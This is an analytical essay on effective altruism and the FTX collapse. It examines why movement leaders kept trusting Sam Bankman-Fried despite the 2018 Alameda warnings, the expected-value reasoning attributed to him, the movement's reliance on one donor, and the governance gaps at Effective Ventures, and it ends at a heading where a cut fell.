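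Cowen's colleague Robin Hanson had described effective altruism more simply, as a youth movement, after speaking at one of its conferences in 2015. He thought it had the usual core belief of such movements, that older people have run things badly and so a new generation should take over. In his view, its members preferred founding organisations to improving old ones, trusted their own reasoning over the experts', and knew little about the details of any charitable field. They also worried that their older selves would go back on their commitments, which a lifetime pledge is meant to prevent.

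Hanson thought youth movements often exaggerate to motivate people. His example was MacAskill's claim that the best charities are hundreds of times better than merely good ones. He first cited data presented at the conference that seemed to contradict this claim, but later accepted the correction that the data compared different ways of achieving the same effect, so they couldn't show how much better one kind of charity is than another. Many people discussed his talk with him afterwards, and none disputed that effective altruism was a youth movement. This is only weak evidence that they agreed, since people at a conference are often polite to the speaker.

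His forecast was fairly hopeful. He thought the members of a successful youth movement form a strong bond within their generation, gain skills, moderate their views and become influential together, as the 1960s counterculture and then the libertarians had done. If he is right, effective altruism lacked families and pastoral care in 2022 partly because its members were young, and they would create these or find them elsewhere as they needed them. But a youth movement that doesn't teach its members' children, as churches do, has to keep recruiting strangers to outlast its first generation, and a scandal makes that much harder.

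### Objections to the comparison

Effective altruists usually describe effective altruism as a question and a method. MacAskill has compared it to science, as an honest attempt to find out what is true. On this view, members can change their minds about any cause without giving up anything essential. Hanson thought this description was empty because hardly anyone opposes using evidence. He compared it to an "effective cars" movement whose members discover that cars are for getting to work, not for use as plant pots.

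Berg's more serious objection is that effective altruists have often criticised people who haven't taken it up, which they would have no grounds to do if it were an optional project, like pottery. Singer, for example, criticised the media mogul David Geffen for giving millions to an arts centre in New York, and plainly meant that Geffen had done something wrong. Effective altruists therefore seem to believe something about how everyone should live. But that only shows that effective altruism is a moral view, like vegetarianism or socialism, and not that it is a religion.

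Some members already have a religion, though 86 per cent of respondents to the survey that Roser and colleagues cite were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. Christians, Jews and Buddhists have all formed groups within the movement. Contributors to the volume mostly find effective altruism useful but incomplete. David Manheim, for example, argues that Orthodox Jews can learn from it how to give well, but can't accept the whole framework because Jewish law comes first. Lara Buchak, a Christian philosopher, writes in the foreword that she first assumed effective altruism was a Christian movement. She thinks religion and effective altruism can seem like rivals because both ask people to organise their lives around a single aim.

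Some people combine effective altruism with a religion. Leah Libresco Sargeant, who considers herself an effective altruist, defended the movement to Christian listeners on a podcast from Plough (2023). On another podcast, Hope in Source, Austin Chen of the charitable funding platform Manifund described marrying in a Catholic church and expecting to have his daughter baptised there. He said his religion took up a small part of his waking life and effective altruism a large part. For him, the Church provided the ceremonies and a tradition for his child. The movement's own lack of ritual would matter less if many members had such a background, but most did not.

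"Religion" is often only an insult. In *EA is not religious enough*, Lawrence Newport calls it a useless criticism, because political activists and sports fans also have chants, special words and heroes whom nobody may criticise. According to Reason, the writer Tara Isabella Burton defines religion as meaning, purpose, community and ritual. Effective altruism had the first three by 2022, but many political parties have them too. The Cherwell headline and Ari Schulman's critique in The New Atlantis use the word "cult", which is harsher and fits less well, because the movement had no single leader whom members had to obey and most people could stop turning up.

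### A thicker community or a thinner one

Newport wants effective altruists to study and imitate the Quakers. In 1688 a group of Quakers made the first religious protest against slavery in the American colonies, and a century later Quakers led the campaign against the British slave trade. They also won an exemption from the Marriage Act of 1753 because they could prove their weddings with certificates signed by everyone present. Newport suggests starting small, for example with meetings held mostly in silence. *Fractal altruism and Quakers*, written by a Quaker, recommends rotating jobs, having a group that gets to know all the members and finds each a suitable task, and choosing separate people to give personal support. These practices don't require belief in God, but many of the people who make them work do believe, and the commune studies suggest that belief may matter.

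One danger of a thick community is that it can expel critics who are right. Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker in Pennsylvania, sprayed fake blood on slaveholding Quakers and lay down across the door of their meeting house. He was right about slavery, and several meetings expelled him. Groups that people find hard to leave can also protect abusive members. In Boston, Catholic leaders moved priests accused of abusing children to new parishes and kept the accusations quiet. Effective altruism had such problems even as a fairly loose movement. In 2023, *Time* magazine reported women's accounts of sexual harassment and abuse in the movement. Women whose jobs, homes and friends all came from the movement presumably had the most to lose by complaining, and a thicker community would put more people in that position.

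Other members wanted the opposite. After the collapse, one argued that effective altruism should be more like the scientific method and less like an identity that takes over people's lives. Under this proposal, funders would be more sceptical of spending on recruitment and would report it separately from spending on malaria or pandemics. They would support community groups for a limited time, after which the groups would have to find outside donors, who might be better judges of their value. In *The sad decline of effective altruism*, one of the first people to take the 10 per cent pledge complains that members confused the idea with the pleasure of finding a community. But fewer people would stay in a movement with less community, since friends seem to have been a main reason why people stayed involved. Berg also suggests that a small, committed core may achieve more than a large group with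 weak ties.

In 2022 a close-knit community could have helped most after the collapse. A hardship fund built from members' own contributions could have paid the rent of people who lost their grants in November. Such a community might have done less to expose the fraud. After 1750 Quaker meetings sent members to question suspects and witnesses, and they expelled even their own officers. But Joseph Lovell, an officer of one London meeting, had already gone bankrupt when he lost his membership in 1757, and many of the others whom the meetings punished for dishonesty had also failed publicly. Judging by that record, a similar body would have expelled Bankman-Fried soon after 11 November, too late for FTX's customers. The threat of expulsion might have deterred him earlier, although the threat of prison evidently had not.

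A thin movement would have suffered less embarrassment, because people don't usually blame a method for a crime by someone who uses it. Fewer people would have depended on it for their friends and their sense of purpose. FTX's grantees would still have lost their money, since a rich man can set up a fund for pandemic research whether or not its staff share a social community. The member who argued for a thinner movement thought FTX would probably not have existed without effective altruism's institutions. If so, a thinner movement might have prevented the fraud, but it would also have raised less money for its causes.

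A profession, unlike a method, can expel its members, as when doctors or accountants lose their licences. British solicitors often have to ask where a client's money came from before they handle it. Under a similar rule, the movement's grantmakers and charity directors would have had to ask Bankman-Fried the same question in the spring of 2022, whatever they thought of him as a person. He might well have satisfied them, because professional investors had examined FTX and given him hundreds of millions of dollars.

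## Why did people who knew Sam Bankman-Fried go on trusting him?

In April 2018 about half the staff of Alameda Research resigned after failing to remove Bankman-Fried as chief executive. Nearly all of them were effective altruists, and some warned the movement's leaders about him. Four years later Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter, texted MacAskill to ask whether he would vouch for Bankman-Fried. MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" By then some of the people who had resigned were trading on FTX.

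### How belonging replaces checking

A lender who doesn't know a borrower asks for accounts, a contract and collateral. Friends often skip these, because they know a lot about one another and expect anyone who cheats to lose his place in the group. This usually does no harm, since most people are honest. But what friends know about each other may not be what a lender needs to know. A colleague may be vegan, give away half his salary and argue carefully about ethics, and still not keep proper records of his trades.

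Affinity fraud exploits the trust that members of a group place in one another. In 1989 John G. Bennett Jr., an evangelical Christian in Pennsylvania, set up the Foundation for New Era Philanthropy. He offered to double the money that charities left with him for a few months, and said that rich anonymous donors would supply the difference. The donors did not exist, and Bennett paid early depositors with money from later ones. Christian colleges and missions recommended New Era to one another in good faith, because it had paid them. Albert Meyer, who taught accounting at a Christian college in Michigan, noticed that New Era's tax return showed far too little interest for the sums it was supposed to hold. The college ignored his warnings. New Era went bankrupt in May 1995 with losses of more than $100 million, and Bennett later received a 12-year prison sentence.

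Shared faith helped persuade people to trust Bennett, but he also took money from secular philanthropists, who could see that he had always paid on time.

FTX fits the definition only in part. Most of its victims were customers who had probably never heard of effective altruism. The movement gave Alameda its first staff, first large loans and much of its good reputation in 2017 and 2018, before the fraud, which prosecutors dated from 2019.

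### The split at Alameda

Bankman-Fried founded Alameda with Tara Mac Aulay, who had just been running the Centre for Effective Altruism. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published in March 2023, reconstructed what followed from documents and interviews with seven people. The founders planned to give half of the profits to effective altruist causes. Luke Ding, a former currency trader who donated to the movement, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, another donor, lent $110 million in the cryptocurrency ether. TIME's sources said that other lenders would have taken months to provide a similar amount and would never have offered such good terms.

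Within months the managers were complaining about the accounts. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer at the firm, told TIME that they did not know how much money it had, and that Bankman-Fried kept pushing for more trades and transfers than they could track. She said he treated the firm's own capital and its trading money as one pool. Other sources accused him of hiding shortcuts and of having inappropriate relationships with subordinates. He declined, through a lawyer, to answer TIME's questions.

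Bouscal gave more detail on the movement's forum in November 2022, commenting on the post in which Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues announced their resignation from the Future Fund. She guessed that Alameda had made $10 million to $30 million by exploiting the higher price of bitcoin in Japan, and had then lost nearly all of it. She wrote that Alameda lost some on a large bet on ether, some on a token that crashed before the firm could sell it, and a couple of million more when a set of transfers failed to arrive and nobody noticed until the coins had lost about 90 per cent of their value. She was writing from memory and warned that the details might be substantially wrong. She acknowledged that she had probably clashed with Bankman-Fried more than anyone else at the firm had.

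In early April 2018 four executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley. In their planning document, which TIME saw, they accused him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results. They also wrote that colleagues did not trust him to meet investors alone. At the meeting they offered to buy him out and threatened to leave if he refused. He listened in silence, walked out, and returned the next day to say he was staying. The four resigned, and so did roughly half of the 30 employees. Mac Aulay, an Australian whose visa depended on her job, soon had to leave the United States.

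Bankman-Fried could refuse because he was the firm's only legal owner. A document seen by TIME indicates that early executives believed they had agreed to an arrangement leaving him with 40 per cent. Kerry Vaughan, who had friends at Alameda but did not work there, wrote in the comments under the resignation notice that Bankman-Fried had registered the firm in his own name, and that this had not seemed a problem "because everyone trusted each other as EAs". If Vaughan is right, the founders skipped basic legal paperwork because of their shared identity.

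A former employee, writing as ftxthrowaway, replied that Vaughan's summary was inaccurate. The employee objected mainly to the claim that Bankman-Fried had used his legal ownership to cheat people out of their shares, and also denied Vaughan's suggestion that the severance agreements stopped people from criticising him. But the employee thought Vaughan was closest to the truth about the risk-taking and poor controls. Bouscal, who confirmed from a private joke that the writer had worked there, thought the account of the ownership dispute "overstated but not fundamentally inaccurate". Another person who resigned after about three months has written that Alameda paid him cash for a stake agreed only verbally, and that he considered this fair. None of them addressed the remark about trust, which remains second-hand. Many young companies without shared ideals are also slow to put share agreements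 in writing.

### Who heard about it

Four people told TIME that Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky about Bankman-Fried in the weeks before the confrontation and the months after it. The warnings reportedly concerned his honesty, his control of the company and his relationships with subordinates. None of those who gave warnings said they had reported a specific crime or foreseen anything like the fraud at FTX.

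MacAskill gave his side a year later, after the investigation commissioned by Effective Ventures had ended. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024) he wrote that he heard about the dispute only afterwards. People who had left described Bankman-Fried to him as reckless, uninterested in management and inclined to double down rather than accept a lower return, and they thought Alameda would fail. He did not mention complaints about honesty, and readers of the post asked him why TIME's account was so different.

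Their accounts of the relationships also conflict. In *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, MacAskill said that he learned of only one relationship, in mid-2022, and had no reason to think it improper. Bouscal told TIME that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018. MacAskill said on the podcast that he did not remember a threat, and that he had since contacted the person concerned, who did not think he had meant to intimidate her. He remembered the conversation as tense, but about something else.

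In 2018, the trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism also considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda and took no action, according to a single source in Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022). Bankman-Fried was then on the board of the Centre's American arm, and he stepped down in 2019. MacAskill says that an employee had suggested he leave because he added neither diversity nor special skills, and because the Centre now employed people who had left Alameda unhappy with him.

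Shared identity can't easily explain why leaders discounted these warnings, because the people giving them belonged to the movement too. Mac Aulay had run one of its main organisations, so if membership were enough to make someone believable, she should have been at least as believable as Bankman-Fried. One senior member told TIME that some leaders distrusted her because of internal politics at the Centre. But Bankman-Fried was an old friend of MacAskill's, and before he founded Alameda he had been one of the largest donors to the Centre and to 80,000 Hours. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (2024) estimates that he gave 80,000 Hours at least a tenth of the money it raised in its first six years.

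### Why the warnings lost their force

The people who left Alameda had predicted that it would fail, but it made Bankman-Fried a billionaire. This seemed to refute them, even to several of them. MacAskill writes that in 2022 former employees, investors and advisers who had quarrelled with Bankman-Fried were advising the Future Fund, accepting its grants or trading on FTX. One kept most of his savings on the exchange. Another wrote in March 2023 that he had "conceded epistemic defeat", since Bankman-Fried was the one with the billions. MacAskill sent his account to several people who had left or reduced their investment, and they told him it was accurate.

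When the prediction made by Bankman-Fried's critics failed, people also stopped believing their complaints about his conduct, though these were sound. Alameda's later profits did not show that it had kept good accounts in 2018 or that he had told investors the truth. A firm with poor controls can do very well while prices rise, and cryptocurrency prices rose enormously in 2020 and 2021.

Former critics also had a financial reason to trust Bankman-Fried again. A reader of MacAskill's post objected that their return to dealing with FTX proves nothing, because being close to FTX gave people access to its money. "Everyone's salaries depended on them not knowing or disseminating this information", the reader wrote, adding that this is usually more subconscious than a cover-up.

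A commenter from Lightcone, the Californian organisation that runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote under the resignation notice that almost every leader of the movement they had talked to had said to assume Bankman-Fried lied more than most people. Lightcone took a Future Fund grant anyway, because it thought it acceptable to take money from people whose values it considered bad. The commenter did not regret taking the grant, but regretted being more hesitant to criticise FTX afterwards. Nearly everyone who passed on a concern had asked for confidentiality and seemed afraid of what Bankman-Fried might do. So the warnings spread privately among people in California, while 80,000 Hours and others in Britain, whom the commenter knew less well, were promoting him.

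Another person who had long thought badly of Bankman-Fried asked in the same discussion what anyone expected them to have done. They had told people not to trust him, but they had no evidence of a crime to take to the authorities, and public accusations would have come close to slander. They also admitted they were afraid he would hate them forever.

Trust in fellow members partly explains what happened in 2022, especially MacAskill's trust in Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. That September, MacAskill heard that FTX was seeking money from Saudi investors. He thought this was odd and asked Singh whether anything was wrong with the company, and Singh said no. He had also asked Singh why people who meant to give their money away lived in a luxury complex in the Bahamas, and had accepted his answer that little else was suitable. People who knew Singh described him as kind, thoughtful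 and honest. Singh later pleaded guilty to fraud, though MacAskill doesn't know how much Singh knew when they spoke. MacAskill now thinks he has been too quick to assume that anyone who seems to be "part of the EA team" is honest.

### The coin that could destroy the world

Many people blamed the movement's philosophy. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and believed the only moral rule that mattered was the greatest good for the greatest number. She said he did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted into this (Godoy and Cohen, *Sam Bankman-Fried played by his own rules, Caroline Ellison testifies*). He told her that large gambles were fine if their expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by probability, was positive. Her example was a coin flip that would cost him $10 million on tails and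 win him more than $10 million on heads (Michigan Public, 2023). In a larger version, he was willing to let tails destroy the world as long as heads made it twice as good, according to a courtroom report reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023).

Suppose a donor has 100 and can stake all of it on a fair coin. Heads turns the 100 into 210, and tails leaves nothing. The average outcome is 105, so a donor who cares only about expected value should take the bet. The same argument applies to every later flip.

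| Flips | Chance of having anything left | Fortune if every flip wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 210 | 105 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 4,084 | 128 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 166,799 | 163 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | About 278 million | 265 |

After 20 flips the donor is almost certainly ruined, although the expected value has more than doubled. It keeps rising only because there is a tiny chance of a huge fortune.

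Altruists have some reason to take more risk than other people. A second million pounds makes little difference to someone who already has one, but it buys nearly as many bed nets as the first. Taking more risk doesn't require staking everything each time. A donor who staked about 4.5 per cent of their money on each flip could never lose all of it, and would typically see it grow by about 0.1 per cent per flip.

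The calculation also changes when the gambler can lose other people's money. Suppose tails loses the donor's 100 and another 80 that belongs to customers. The expected value falls from 105 to 65, which is less than the 100 the donor already has, so the donor should refuse the bet. A commenter under the resignation notice argued that Bankman-Fried wrongly treated zero as the worst possible result, when he could also harm his customers and the movement.

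MacAskill argues that the fraud made no sense even for a utilitarian, because its expected value was plainly terrible. He had wondered whether a spreadsheet with a name like "cost-benefit analysis of fraud" would emerge at the trial, but none did. He cites *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar criminals by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, which found that such people seldom weigh costs and benefits carefully. They often have good reputations, and they drift into wrongdoing while everyone around them applauds.

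Some testimony suggests otherwise. According to White's *The FTX trial, day five*, Bankman-Fried asked Ellison in 2021 to work out what would happen if Alameda put another $3 billion into venture investments and prices then fell. She told him that Alameda would find it almost impossible to repay its loans if lenders called them all in, and she believed that it would then have to use customers' money. He accepted the danger she had estimated and made the investments, though her analysis did not calculate that fraud would pay.

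Ellison also said that being around Bankman-Fried's way of thinking had gradually made her more comfortable doing things she knew were wrong. A doctrine could more plausibly contribute to fraud this way than through deliberate calculation, because it only has to make rules against lying seem negotiable. But Ellison was a cooperating witness hoping for a lighter sentence, so it suited her to say she had fallen under someone's influence. Bouscal, who had no such reason to be kind to the movement, thought Bankman-Fried's character had nothing to do with effective altruism. He had always seemed to her more interested in power than in doing good, though she asked people to give that guess very little weight.

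In a reply to MacAskill, one member argued that effective altruists made up about a millionth of the world's population but had committed more than a tenth of the largest financial frauds in history, and that this was hard to explain as bad luck. But the second figure rests on one fraud, and people only made the comparison because that fraud had happened. Effective altruists were also far more likely than most people to work in finance and cryptocurrency, where large frauds are possible.

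The coin flips may explain why people trusted Bankman-Fried better than they explain why he stole. If 1,024 people each bet everything on ten coin flips in a row, about one of them will win every time. That person will be enormously rich and look like a genius, and a movement searching for a billionaire donor is likely to meet him and none of the others. Before MacAskill agreed to advise the Future Fund, he consulted a successful investor, who said of Bankman-Fried, "He is a god." MacAskill now thinks that Bankman-Fried "got corrupted by his own success" after his gambles kept paying off.

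Accepting Bankman-Fried's money was a bet too. Suppose a movement expects gifts worth 160 and fears a scandal that would do 1,000 worth of damage. If the chance of scandal is 5 per cent, the expected damage is 50 and the money looks worth taking. If the chance is 20 per cent, the expected damage is 200, which is more than the gifts are worth. The decision therefore depends on the chance of scandal, which nobody knew. In March 2022 forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year at 1.3 per cent. A reader of MacAskill's post had put the annual risk at 10 per cent in November 2021 and cut it to 5 per cent the following March. This reader had in mind hackers and bad investments, not fraud, and lost some of their own savings in the bankruptcy. No public document shows that the movement's leaders made such a calculation.

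### The outsiders he also fooled

Large investment firms, including Sequoia and BlackRock, invested in FTX though they did not share Bankman-Fried's ideals. Michael Lewis, a well-known financial writer, followed him around for months and, by MacAskill's account, reported no signs of fraud. FTX's employees kept their own money on the exchange. Ellison testified that Alameda sent lenders balance sheets that hid about $10 billion borrowed from FTX customers. She said that when she worried in 2020 that the auditors would notice Alameda's use of customer funds, Bankman-Fried told her they would not look at that.

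The examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court found no evidence that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of FTX's outside law firms, had known of the fraud, and no red flags in its work. He was more critical of another firm, as the title of ABA Journal's *Fenwick & West 'closely intersected' with FTX's improper operations and management* indicates. Fenwick & West said that it stood by its work and that the examiner had found no wrongdoing by the firm.

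This is strong evidence that an ordinary friend or grantee could not have detected the fraud, but weaker evidence that the movement's leaders judged Bankman-Fried well, since they had heard things that an investor in 2021 probably had not. The leaders also took reassurance from the investors, who had little reason to look for fraud in a company whose rising value was making them money. MacAskill now thinks that collecting people's opinions of Bankman-Fried would have helped a little, and knowing how FTX was run would have helped much more. FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. Anyone negotiating a gift of tens of millions of dollars could have asked about these without accusing Bankman-Fried of anything.

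### What the Mintz investigation covered

Soon after the collapse, Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX and Alameda. Jason Halperin, the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, reported that Mintz had reviewed tens of thousands of documents, held dozens of interviews and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud (Halperin 2023). He added that this was consistent with the trial testimony of Ellison, Singh and Gary Wang, who said that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. Effective Ventures did not publish the report because it did not want to reveal confidences or give up legal privilege.

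People could have ignored signs of Bankman-Fried's bad character without knowing of a crime. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the board of Effective Ventures over its handling of FTX, called for an external investigation with public results. She believed that some leaders had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, and afterwards shown no interest in reform. Rob Bensinger, in *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?*, complained that nobody was being paid to find out whether the movement had made mistakes. He had understood the Mintz investigation to be only about legal risk, but later guessed that it was slightly broader.

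*We need an independent investigation* makes the fullest case for a public inquiry, but agrees that the movement's leaders almost certainly did not know about the fraud and could not have been expected to foresee it. It cites a *New Yorker* report that in July 2022 someone warned a private Slack channel for leaders that a government body was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. A participant told the magazine that the message got "surprisingly little engagement". MacAskill said he did not recall seeing it.

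Those who opposed speaking out had reasons too. MacAskill wrote that public statements could provoke unfair lawsuits against other people, and that Mintz had warned him in 2023 that publishing his own account might influence witnesses. A reader thought admitting mistakes would lead the public to blame the movement for one man's crime. These are good reasons to wait for the end of the trial and the settlement with the bankruptcy estate, but both were over by the end of 2023.

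A proper inquiry could distinguish between the explanations, because the records should look different under each. If shared identity mattered most, the movement's organisations should have checked Bankman-Fried less thoroughly than outside donors of similar size. Their checks can be compared with a policy from February 2021, when the Centre for Effective Altruism said, after American prosecutors had charged Ben Delo, another cryptocurrency billionaire who gave to the movement, that an outside firm would research anyone giving more than $20,000 a year. The Centre's files should show what that firm was asked about Bankman-Fried and what it found.

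If people trusted him mainly because of his money, their opinions of him should have improved as his fortune grew, and those who took his grants should have voiced fewer doubts than equally well-informed people who did not. Emails from 2018 and 2019, when he was a useful donor but not yet a billionaire, would show whether leaders had already dismissed the 2018 complaints about him. If effective altruist doctrine contributed, there should be messages in which someone admits doubts about his honesty but argues that the good his money could do was worth the risk. If he was simply a very good liar, people who had heard those complaints in full and had nothing to gain from him should have trusted him as much as everyone else did.

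## How did so much come to depend on one donor, and which safeguards were missing?

In May 2022 estimates put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion, and he intended to give nearly all of it away. By September his Future Fund had promised less than 1 per cent of that sum. Effective altruism's dependence on him therefore looks very different depending on whether one counts the fortune, the promises or the payments.

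### The fortune and the grants

In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) used "potential funding" to mean the assets of people who plan to give them to the movement's causes. He estimated that a 5 per cent return on all potential funding would be about $2 billion a year, which implies a total of about $40 billion. Gary Wang, who had founded FTX with Bankman-Fried, had $5.9 billion and meant to give away most of it. Together, Bankman-Fried and Wang held about three-quarters of all potential funding.

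The Future Fund planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and by 1 September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) adds $50 million promised by the Fund's outside regrantors. That may count some grants twice, because the Fund's total for June already included the regrantors' grants. *Future Fund*, an entry on the movement's forum, says the Fund made only about $100 million in grants. Some of the difference is probably money that the Fund promised but never sent.

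Open Philanthropy gave away far more. It recommended over $400 million of grants in 2021 (Karnofsky and Berger 2022, *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*) and over $650 million in 2022 (Berger 2023, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*).

| What is counted | From Bankman-Fried and FTX | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Potential funding, May 2022 | $24 billion, plus Wang's $5.9 billion | About 75% |
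| Grants by the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, 2022 | $160 million by 1 September | About 20% |
| Longtermist grants on public record, early 2022 | $97 million | About 70% |
| Grants for building the movement itself, 2022 | About $40 million | About 33% |

The 20 per cent would be lower still if it included GiveWell's ordinary donors. The 70 per cent comes from a reader's breakdown of *Historical EA funding data*, a spreadsheet of public grants, and is too high because Open Philanthropy announced its grants months late. Even so, some causes clearly depended on FTX much more than others. Most of the $2.6 billion in the spreadsheet since 2012 had gone to global health, where FTX gave little. Someone buying bed nets could have lost FTX's money without much trouble, while someone starting a pandemic research group in 2022 quite possibly had no other funder.

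Over a longer period, the movement relied much more on Moskovitz and Tuna than on Bankman-Fried. By one member's count, Open Philanthropy supplied about 63 per cent of the money spent on building the movement between 2012 and mid-2023, and the Future Fund about 15 per cent.

### Planning on money nobody had given

MacAskill once worried that Moskovitz and Tuna were a fluke, and that the movement could lose most of its money if their interests changed or Facebook's shares collapsed. The rise of FTX reassured him. He estimated that about $200 million spent on the movement had generated more than $30 billion in potential funding, a return of 150 to 1, and he expected other very rich donors to follow. But the fortunes of Bankman-Fried and Wang alone came to $29.9 billion, so nearly all of that return came from one company. MacAskill thought the ratio would still be well above 10 to 1 for someone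 who doubted the movement could repeat FTX's success.

He wrote that total funding could fall a lot, "especially if FTX crashes", and that cryptocurrency is volatile and hard to value. But he was more worried about spending too slowly. A 5 per cent return on the two FTX fortunes would be about $1.5 billion a year, and he guessed that the Future Fund would give $300 million in 2022, which left $1.2 billion a year unspent. He therefore wanted projects that could absorb large sums and more willingness to experiment.

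One of his arguments was that if the movement built organisations able to spend money well, it could later decide not to use them, whereas if it built nothing it would have no choice. This is true of a spreadsheet or a grant application system, but less true of a research institute, because its staff have left other jobs and signed leases. Closing it does them a good deal of harm, and they had no say in how fast the donors' plans grew.

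### What happens to a grantee

Suppose a research group spends $50,000 a month. A donor promises it $1.2 million over two years, in instalments of $300,000 every six months. The first instalment arrives on 1 July. By 1 November the group has $100,000 left, and that month the donor goes bankrupt. The director may have to put the remaining money aside, because it could belong to the donor's creditors.

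| Group | If it can spend what is left | If it must set the donor's money aside |
|---|---|---|
| One donor, no reserve | Closes after two months | Closes at once |
| One donor, six months' costs in reserve | Closes after eight months | Closes after six months |
| Two donors paying half each, no reserve | Five months at full size, or half its size indefinitely | Half its size, for as long as the other donor pays |

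A reserve lets the group keep all its staff for longer, which helps if it can replace the grant within about six months. A second donor saves half the jobs permanently. If the creditors also demand the $200,000 already spent, the group with one donor and no reserve is insolvent, because it owes $300,000 and has $100,000. The group with a reserve can pay, but has only enough money left for two months.

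It is hard for any charity to build reserves, and effective altruism's method may have made it harder. Donors who ask what their next dollar would achieve will see a charity with a year's costs in the bank as a poor place to give, although that reserve may be what keeps it running.

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, was a stronger grantee because it had other donors, few of whom had any connection with cryptocurrency. Another Bankman-Fried foundation had promised it a grant in instalments, and in November 2022 it learned that the instalments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. Fortune reported that ProPublica's leaders told staff they would use other resources to continue the work.

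A second donor offered less protection within effective altruism because the money so often came from the same source. By one member's count, Open Philanthropy supplied about five-sixths of the 2022 funds of the EA Infrastructure Fund, a seemingly independent donor that pays for local groups and similar projects. Groups that had lost FTX's money all turned to Open Philanthropy in the same weeks. Open Philanthropy's own money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, and shares in Facebook's parent company, the source of much of his fortune, had fallen by about two-thirds that year.

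The shortage affected people who had never applied to Bankman-Fried for money. The effective altruism group in Berlin was looking for a paid community manager when FTX collapsed. The Centre for Effective Altruism had told the organisers that it might not fund the post. With less money available, it decided not to, although the leading candidates had already gone through the hiring process.

### Three trustees and two funders

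Effective Ventures, the legal home of the Centre and many other projects, had five trustees in November 2022. Effective Ventures Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) lists them as MacAskill, Nick Beckstead, Claire Zabel, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Tasha McCauley. Beckstead was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. Zabel led the Open Philanthropy team that funded much of the movement's growth, a job Beckstead had held before her. Three of the five trustees therefore made grants for, or advised, one of the movement's two largest funders.

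A grantmaker who sits on a charity's board knows how the charity is really doing and can act quickly when it needs help. But the same person decides both what the donor should offer and what the charity should accept, and is badly placed to ask the donor awkward questions.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the British half of Effective Ventures in December 2022. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) finds that two trustees' links to FTX made it unclear whether they were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation at any given time. The charity's governing document said how to manage conflicts of interest, but trustees and staff had received no formal training or guidance on what counted as one, and new trustees did not have to declare possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before the collapse.

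The Charity Commission found no evidence of an unmanaged conflict of interest over FTX's gifts, or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests. The British charity also did not depend on those gifts. In the year to June 2022 it received £1,478,708 from the FTX Foundation, less than 3 per cent of its income. Its main funders were individual donors and Open Philanthropy.

Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would have had a limited effect. Everyone involved already knew what Beckstead's job was. Under a proper policy, he and MacAskill would have left the room whenever the board discussed FTX. One of the three remaining trustees worked for the other large funder. Those three might have been more willing to ask for FTX's audited accounts or a list of its directors, but they would still have had to think of asking.

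### Eleven projects and one set of accounts

The accounts list eleven current projects, including 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can, a magazine, and a centre for research on AI governance. Some belonged to the British charity, some to the American one, and many to both. Small projects often share a legal entity because this spares each the cost of its own auditor, payroll and immigration lawyer, but a claim over one project's grant then affects them all.

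Grants and donations to the two charities rose from about £40 million in the year to June 2021 to about £112 million in the following year, excluding a one-off accounting gain. At the end of June 2022 they had net assets of £87.6 million, but most of this was not available for an emergency. Donors had restricted £41.8 million to particular purposes, and another £15 million was the value of Wytham Abbey, a large house near Oxford that Effective Ventures had bought in April for conferences. Free reserves were £25.9 million. The trustees' policy was to hold at least six months' costs in reserve, and after such rapid growth the British charity held only about that much.

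Effective Ventures Foundation had financial policies, but the Charity Commission found that it neither followed them nor regularly reviewed them as its income grew. It had no dedicated finance team until 2022, and it appointed its first legal counsel that July. Its policy was to sell donated cryptocurrency as soon as it arrived, but its American half still held about £1.9 million of it at the end of June.

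An English charity of this size would ordinarily have had most of these safeguards already. The Charity Commission expects every charity to have a conflict-of-interest policy and publishes a guide for trustees on the subject. The voluntary Charity Governance Code recommended a register of interests and a board of five to twelve people, and Effective Ventures met the minimum board size. Its existing trustees chose new ones, which is common, but it meant that nobody outside the board had a right to object. The charity was otherwise fairly conventional. An outside firm audited its accounts and found them fair, and its target of six months' reserves was ambitious by many charities' standards. Its failings were typical of a young organisation whose income had nearly tripled in a year.

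On donors, the Centre at least had its 2021 policy of outside research, though nobody has published the results for Bankman-Fried.

The complaints process was weaker. The Centre employed a community health team to deal with misconduct, but the Centre was a project of Effective Ventures, so anyone complaining about a trustee would be writing to that trustee's own staff. After a second report, about a past safeguarding incident involving another trustee, the Charity Commission said the charity could have clearer processes for complaints. Several people had already warned privately about Bankman-Fried, and they too had no independent body to go to.

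### The critics

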